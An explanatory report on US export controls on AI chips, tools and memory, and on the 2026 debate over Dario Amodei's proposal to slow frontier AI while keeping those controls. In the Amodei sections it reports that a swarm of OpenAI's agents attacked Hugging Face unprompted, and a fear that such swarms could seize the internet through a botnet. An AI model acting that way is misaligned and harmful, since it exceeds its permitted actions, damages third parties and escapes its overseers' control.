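# Export controls and the chip gap during an American AI slowdown

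## What the chip controls cover and why chips limit frontier AI

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines and memory used to make them. These export controls are now also part of the debate over whether American companies should slow their work on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Opponents of a slowdown say China would overtake the United States, and the most common reply is that China lacks the chips to do so.

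In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an American AI slowdown and wanted the export controls to stay in force. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the reasoning for combining the two. If frontier AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely accept them only if something slows China as well. Whether the controls can slow China depends on what AI developers need chips for and what the rules forbid.

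### What developers use chips for

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A developer's supply depends on how many chips it has, how good they are and how long they run. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI chips, unlike ordinary processors, perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, and that only a few companies can make them.

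The length of a training run depends on how many chips a developer has and how fast they are. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A developer with 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months for a training run of 10^26 operations. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take more than nine months. A developer short of chips can wait, train a smaller model, or find a method that gets the same result from fewer operations.

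Training gets the most attention of any use of compute. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection, then usually has it attempt tasks repeatedly and reinforces whatever scored well. But researchers also need compute before any large run to test ideas on smaller models, and most of those ideas fail. A laboratory with few chips tests fewer ideas, or tests them on models too small to show reliably how they will work in a large one.

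Companies also need chips to serve their users. Answering a question takes some compute, and working for hours on a programming job takes far more. A company with too few chips to serve its customers loses the revenue that would have paid for its next model.

A chip shortage can hurt a developer's research, training or business, and the developer has some choice about which. This makes the effect of the controls hard for outsiders to judge. A strong new Chinese model does not prove that its maker has enough chips, since the maker may have cut back on experiments or turned customers away to train it.

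The division between research and serving is also getting less clear, because AI models now do part of the research. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI, as a spectrum. It starts with tasks such as writing code, which laboratories have given to AI for years. At the far end, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium Group judges not yet possible but perhaps close. The further a laboratory moves along that spectrum, the more its chips replace research staff, and the more a chip shortage slows its research.

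### The three inputs that the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricts exports of finished AI chips, chipmaking tools, and high-bandwidth memory. Companies need a licence to export some of these goods, and for many of them BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows strong reasons.

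Finished chips are the most direct of the three. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. American law covers chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods if their makers relied on American technology or equipment, as almost every advanced chip factory does.

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It takes the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Researchers who want to add up a country's chips use a similar idea. They convert each type into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same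 processing power. The makers' published specifications give these values for some of the chips that recur in the debate:

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

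H100-equivalents measure processing power but leave out memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of an H100's processing power. But it moves data to and from memory faster than an H100, and for some of the work of serving users, that speed matters more than processing power. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a better guide to how much training a country can do than to how many users it can serve.

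The controls also cover chipmaking tools, since a country that cannot buy chips may try to make them. The most important tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Pattern size here means half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pattern a machine can print in one exposure is roughly a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

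The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines but is not allowed to sell them to China. A factory with only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, with each pattern slightly offset from the last. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment. The tool controls make each working chip slower and more expensive to produce and keep the best designs out of reach, though they were never likely to stop Chinese production entirely.

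The third input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to give data a short, wide path between them. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 needs about a fiftieth of a second to read them once, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Operators compensate by serving many users with each read, but slow memory still leaves a fast processor idle much of the time.

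An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits how many chips can be finished. An H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A manufacturer of a similar chip with a million processors and three million stacks could finish only half a million chips, and buying more lithography machines to make processors would not raise that number. ABC News notes that HBM is in short supply worldwide, so even buyers not subject to export controls have to compete for it.

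### From the first rule to the H200 decision

BIS released the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. According to JD Supra, part of it took effect that same day, although it was not officially published until 13 October. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment and support for Chinese chip production. At first it restricted a chip only if the chip had both high processing power and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China.

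On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that gap. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists three rules from that day. One covered chips, one covered chipmaking equipment, and one added companies to the Entity List, the American register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of connection speed and relied on processing power, in total and per unit of chip area. In a later release, BIS said the purpose was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell just below the new thresholds.

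The 2023 changes also applied to Chinese companies abroad. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied, which suggests that exporters were still unsure of it.

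The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to memory on 2 December 2024, after which they covered all three inputs. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and the related software and technology. BIS also extended its jurisdiction over equipment made outside the United States, which it said was "to impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips.

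In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which went much further than earlier controls. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule took effect on 13 January, and companies were due to comply from 15 May (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so it never came into operation. The administration gave no full replacement, and for the next year and a half exporters could not be certain which parts of the older guidance still applied.

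Policy on sales to China changed repeatedly in the same period. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which in practice stopped the sales. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's processing power. ABC News reports that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States, which Trump called a tariff.

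BIS turned this into regulation on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X pass both tests. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, fails both. The conditions are fairly demanding:

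- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory must test the chips on American soil before they go.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries.

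The cap limits China's purchases of each product to half of American sales, so the more H200s Americans buy, the more China may import, with no fixed limit on total computing power. However, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had told Congress that very few H200s had gone to China.

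### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

All of these rules dealt with where chips went and who owned them. A Chinese company could still rent the best American chips in another country, and its engineers could use them over a network without leaving China. This remote access was lawful because BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009, well before anyone trained large AI models, that supplying computing capacity over a network did not fall under the export regulations. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Companies built businesses on remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of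 Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The rule that ended this has several dates. BIS put 15 November 2026 on its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 16 November for the filing of the text for public inspection, and 19 November for its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It took effect on publication, so 19 November is the date that counts in law. ("Super Intelligence" in the title is simply the term that an executive order has put in place of "artificial intelligence".)

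The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere abroad. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that served them before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

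Morrison Foerster give the threshold for a significant volume as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or about 333 B200s, which is low by the standards of frontier AI. At the rate assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a set of centres networked to work as one, so a Chinese company might rent a little below the limit at many separate sites. That could help with experiments or serving users, but would be of little use for one large training run, which needs its chips closely connected.

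BIS left some openings in the licence requirement. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, although somebody has to check that the chips are not used for other work. The requirement applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States therefore appears to fall outside it. BIS will also consider applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to shipping a Blackwell chip to China, so a Chinese company could in principle get permission to rent chips abroad that it could not import.

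A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with Chinese users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse standing under the export rules. Other changes make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's, and the rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

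It is uncertain how firmly BIS will enforce these controls. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called that unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, after months of holding back. Lawsuits are also possible. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

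### What may be sold now, and what Congress could change

In early December 2026, an American company may sell China the H200 and comparable or weaker chips if BIS grants a licence. It is unlikely to get one for Blackwell chips. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a sale from stock held in another country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, still faces a presumption of denial. HBM and the more advanced chipmaking tools remain controlled, and there is no prospect of approval for EUV machines. Renting chips abroad requires a licence only above the threshold.

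Almost all of the chip controls are set by regulation rather than statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change the rules without advance notice or public comment, and BIS used that power for the H200 decision in January. An administration can therefore tighten the controls quickly, or loosen them just as quickly in a trade negotiation. I think people too easily forget this when they plan a slowdown of a year or more as if the chip gap were fixed.

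[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "People who treat the chip gap as a fixed fact, and plan a slowdown of a year or more around it, easily forget this."]

Congress could make the controls harder to undo by writing them into law, though a bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027, but pressure for tighter rules comes from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security had been jeopardised, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's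 chief executive put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The H200 licences are an obvious target. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang defends them by arguing that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, while Amodei argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group considers two clear directions for policy. In one, Trump makes a deal that sends Chinese demand for remote access through the large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the new rule strictly and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks an unclear policy somewhere between the two is more likely,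 partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

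## The view that chip controls give America time to slow down

Many of the people who want American companies to slow their work on frontier AI also want to keep the export controls or tighten them. Their argument for combining the two has four steps:

1. Developers need a great deal of compute to build and run frontier AI, and talent or better methods make up for only part of a shortage.
2. China cannot get enough compute while the United States and its allies restrict advanced chips, the tools to make them and high-bandwidth memory.
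3. The best American models will therefore stay ahead of the best Chinese ones, and American developers can give up part of that lead to work on safety without falling behind.
4. The controls and the slowdown support each other. Controls lengthen the lead, which allows a longer slowdown, and the slowdown turns the lead into time for safety work.

Supporters can cite both American officials and Chinese executives for their claims about compute. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) granted that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but thought compute was likely to decide the outcome. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem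 and that bans on advanced chips were. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in May 2025. Executives who want the bans lifted have a reason to stress the harm, and both remarks are now fairly old, but the remarks are consistent with Feith's testimony.

It is less certain that having more chips leads to better models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits American and allied innovation and the export controls for a substantial lead in compute. But according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic warned in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation works well enough, China can stay close behind with far fewer chips.

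How much lead America needs also depends on what it would use the lead for. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China and argues that ordinary safety rules would cost developers only a percent or two. That is a good case for testing and reporting requirements, but a much weaker one for a year-long slowdown, which could use up the whole lead.

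### How Amodei came to propose a slowdown

Amodei supported the controls long before he supported a slowdown. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, published the opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. They expected AI to surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and called for strong export controls to keep the United States ahead.

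Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. Many observers concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the release made the controls "more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

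ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces part of the essay's main argument, which is about whether China can get millions of chips. If it can, Amodei expected a bipolar world in which the United States and China both have extremely powerful AI. China could then direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead. If it cannot, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, he thought this temporary lead might last. He wanted the controls so that democracies would stay ahead, and he did not suggest using any of the lead to slow down.

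A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote at length about the dangers of AI but still regarded a real slowdown as impossible. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, summarises his reasoning that autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei did think a slight moderation was possible. If democracies denied autocracies chips and chipmaking tools for a few years, they would gain a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully. This is the idea behind the third step of the argument above.

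*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) turned that modest allowance into a programme, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

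Amodei also thinks developers could make better use of extra time now than in 2023, when others proposed a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers had little to study. Current models show many of the faults that safety researchers want to understand. Amodei believes that with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

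His attitude to China changed much less. In September he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In 2025 he wanted controls to preserve a lead and perhaps make it permanent, and in 2026 he wanted the same controls but with part of the lead used for safety. These aims compete, because a month that America spends on safety no longer adds to its military margin over China. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead so that there is enough time for both.

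### The three steps and the conditions on China

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". Companies would go on training models and making technical progress, but would take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
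- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that point, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks they would either neglect the safety problems or solve them and be able to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects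 that Amodei never makes clear what a lead consists of. One country might have the better model and the other more robots and factories using AI. Without some way of measuring a lead, nobody can safely use it to slow down.

Amodei therefore asked Washington to lengthen the lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools out of Chinese hands, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes his prediction that such measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, which he called "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important". BIS has since met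 part of his request with its November rule on overseas data centres.

Amodei fears a very destructive swarm within six to twelve months, but the measures against China would widen the lead over several years. A slowdown that started now would therefore have to rely mostly on the lead America already has.

For the third step, Amodei wants any international agreement to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. A secret violation of a broad agreement could shift the balance of power. *AI* (2026), from the conservative American site The Patriot Post, interprets his plan as a bet that the controls will give the United States time to negotiate with China from a position of strength. It objects that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same.

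In November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if he came to doubt that companies could do so. He restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He therefore objects mainly to a pause by America alone.

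The November essay addresses the China objection only briefly. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the reply is that America has other ways to restrain China and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills to protect that advantage. The MATCH Act aims to align allied controls on chipmaking tools with American ones, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

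### Why a talent advantage might not help China

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended the importance of compute in more detail. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has China trailing the United States by three to six months through 2028, and many readers thought this underestimated China. The group replied in *Why America Wins* that the United States had about five times China's AI compute and would probably keep that ratio through 2027.

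A fivefold advantage in chips gives America a lead of only a few months because progress depends on how much compute one project can use, and no single American company has all the American chips. The forecasters assumed that China would quickly gather most of its chips into a national project while American companies stayed separate. Under that assumption, the leading American company would still have somewhat more compute than the Chinese project.

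They then considered whether China could make up the difference with talent. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs, so they assumed, for the sake of argument, that it has two to four times the research talent. They then turned to their model of what happens when AI systems take over AI research. In an extreme case, where AI multiplies the pool of researchers by a thousand and each one is as productive as the best humans, progress speeds up only 25 times because the researchers still have to share the same chips for their experiments. By that reckoning, two to four times the talent barely matters. However, the 25-fold figure comes from the group's own model, and nobody has observed such a research force.

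The forecasters add that neither country gets far ahead in algorithms, because companies read one another's papers, study one another's models and hire one another's staff. This makes a Chinese breakthrough less threatening, but it also limits how long a lead America can build.

*Why America Wins* expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the controls are weakly enforced, but says America could keep a strong lead to 2035 and beyond if they are strongly enforced. It also expects the crucial period for AI to come in 2027 and 2028, and says that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. A long slowdown would push that period towards the years when the paper expects China to make many more of its own chips, so the paper supports a short slowdown better than a long one.

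### An agreement with China or a secure lead

Some writers on AI safety distinguish a slowdown that depends on an international agreement from one that depends on an American lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, a 2025 piece by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes both. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement mostly ends the race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. Under Plan B, there is no such agreement, but the US government makes a long lead a national priority, and developers spend one to three years of that lead on safety.

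Amodei's proposal contains parts of both, though he would not wait for an agreement before slowing down. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei has the priorities wrong. Amodei seems to believe that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would fall back on Plan B only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. Under Plan B, America would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

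So a group that forecast an American win and wanted much stronger enforcement of the controls does not think the resulting lead is enough. A country can win the race by six months and still need six years to make the technology safe. Most of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety work will take. A well-defended lead might cover a good part of the time needed if that is a year or two, but only an agreement could provide many years. Nobody can reliably estimate the time, so Amodei and Lifland are both giving their judgement.

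America needs the controls whatever Beijing does if it relies on its lead, but it can use them as leverage if it wants an agreement. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take the second approach in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual one. This threat works only if Washington would hold back the restrictions, or lift them, once China agreed, and Amodei's "holding the line" leaves less room for that.

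Someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely still has a reason to support controls now, because they would help if talks failed. However, the controls themselves might cause the talks to fail. China's commerce ministry has already called Amodei's essay proof that America seeks technological hegemony.

### Whether American companies would spend the lead

A longer lead does not make anyone slow down. A company that feels secure against Chinese competition could use the extra months to build more powerful models, and a government could use them for military advantage. The argument works only if developers use the lead to work on safety.

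Anthropic has begun to slow down, on a small scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, although Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a tiny part of even a three-month lead.

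Rival American companies would have to slow down too. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google could pass it, and the most capable American models would arrive at about the same time as they would have otherwise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies racing for customers and investors can police themselves. He points out that when Amodei wrote the September essay, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

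The Patriot Post reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in offering access to outside evaluators. That access would help verify a slowdown, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued a month earlier that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. President Trump also rejected the call to slow down. Without his support, companies would struggle to make the agreements that Amodei considers legally difficult.

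*America First*, a newsletter essay, raises a more hopeful possibility: if many foreign models depend on the public capabilities of American ones, an agreement among American laboratories to release new capabilities more slowly would also slow their foreign rivals, and the lead might survive. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release relies on American models. It also notes that companies could slow their releases without slowing their internal progress much. That would protect the lead but do little about the danger that prompted Amodei's proposal, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's research environment.

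## The view that China would take the lead anyway

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days, partly because of China. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Many opponents of a slowdown think China would catch up even with the chip controls in place, but they disagree about how it would do so and whether Washington should tighten or loosen the controls.

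### Who objected, and what they stand to gain

On 14 September, Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). In another post, he wrote that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and "I'm going to keep it that way!" (Hong, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, 2026). Meanwhile, Chinese state media were calling the proposed slowdown an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

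Trump also rejects the danger that a slowdown is meant to reduce. The Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". If there is no danger, a slowdown has no benefit, and even a slight risk of losing to China is reason enough to refuse one. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about safety, and better evidence on chips would not settle it.

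He also has a political stake in the AI building boom. *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) reports that in August he and AI investors were campaigning to save data centres from a public backlash, and that he warned Americans against killing "the Golden Goose". A slowdown could cut investment in data centres.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke against the slowdown calls two days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) by Michael Parekh, a newsletter writer who sides with Huang. Huang later told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people spreading this fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

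Huang's September objections have little to do with China. On 23 September the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein suggested to him that AI companies cannot slow down alone, because they compete with one another and America competes with China. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 冷眸's *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026), Huang disagreed, saying that a carmaker can hold back a car it knows to be unsafe and an AI company can do the same. Ruberry's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (2026) quotes him as saying that if laboratories insist that nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". In August he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). His argument that China has the chips to compete comes from an interview in April, before the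 slowdown debate began.

Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips during a slowdown, and more if Washington loosened the controls. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls him "doubtless talking his agenda and book". But Washington listens to him. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, reports that he also led the push to rename AI "super intelligence", the term BIS now uses.

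Huang accuses the AI companies of wanting relief from existing laws. He is partly right, since Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver so that rivals can agree on safety standards. But according to Parekh's summary of the essay, Amodei also asks for new regulation of every American frontier developer. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) accepts that the executives who backed Amodei may be sincere, but warns that they also have large competitive, financial and political interests.

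Elliot Leavy (2026) raises a different kind of objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the British website UnHerd. He describes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or owning the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Amodei wants tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies. Leavy says that China already leads in open-weight models and that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

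Chip controls do little about China's lead in downloads of open models, because people who download a model run it on their own chips. But China gained that lead while American companies were working at full speed, so the download figures are weak evidence of what a slowdown would change. They better support letting American companies keep publishing open models, which a slowdown could allow for models well below the frontier.

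### Four reasons to expect China to catch up

People who expect China to catch up often give several reasons: the controls leak, China will make its own chips, it can manage with fewer, and the lead is too short anyway. These are separate claims, and some are hard to reconcile.

Perfect enforcement would end smuggling and unlawful rentals abroad, and so remove most of the argument that leaks would let China take the lead. It would not stop licensed sales of the H200 or rentals below the threshold in the November rule, because both are legal. The argument also assumes that American chips matter a great deal to China, since leaks would otherwise be harmless.

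Perfect enforcement of export controls would do much less to weaken the claim that China will soon make enough chips itself. Huang went further in April and said China already has enough. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cited estimates that China can produce only a tenth of America's computing power because it has no EUV machines. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, that China had plenty of older high-bandwidth memory, and that with so much cheap energy it could connect four or ten times as many chips. Strict controls on tools and memory could still slow Chinese production, but they would not remove the machines already in Chinese factories.

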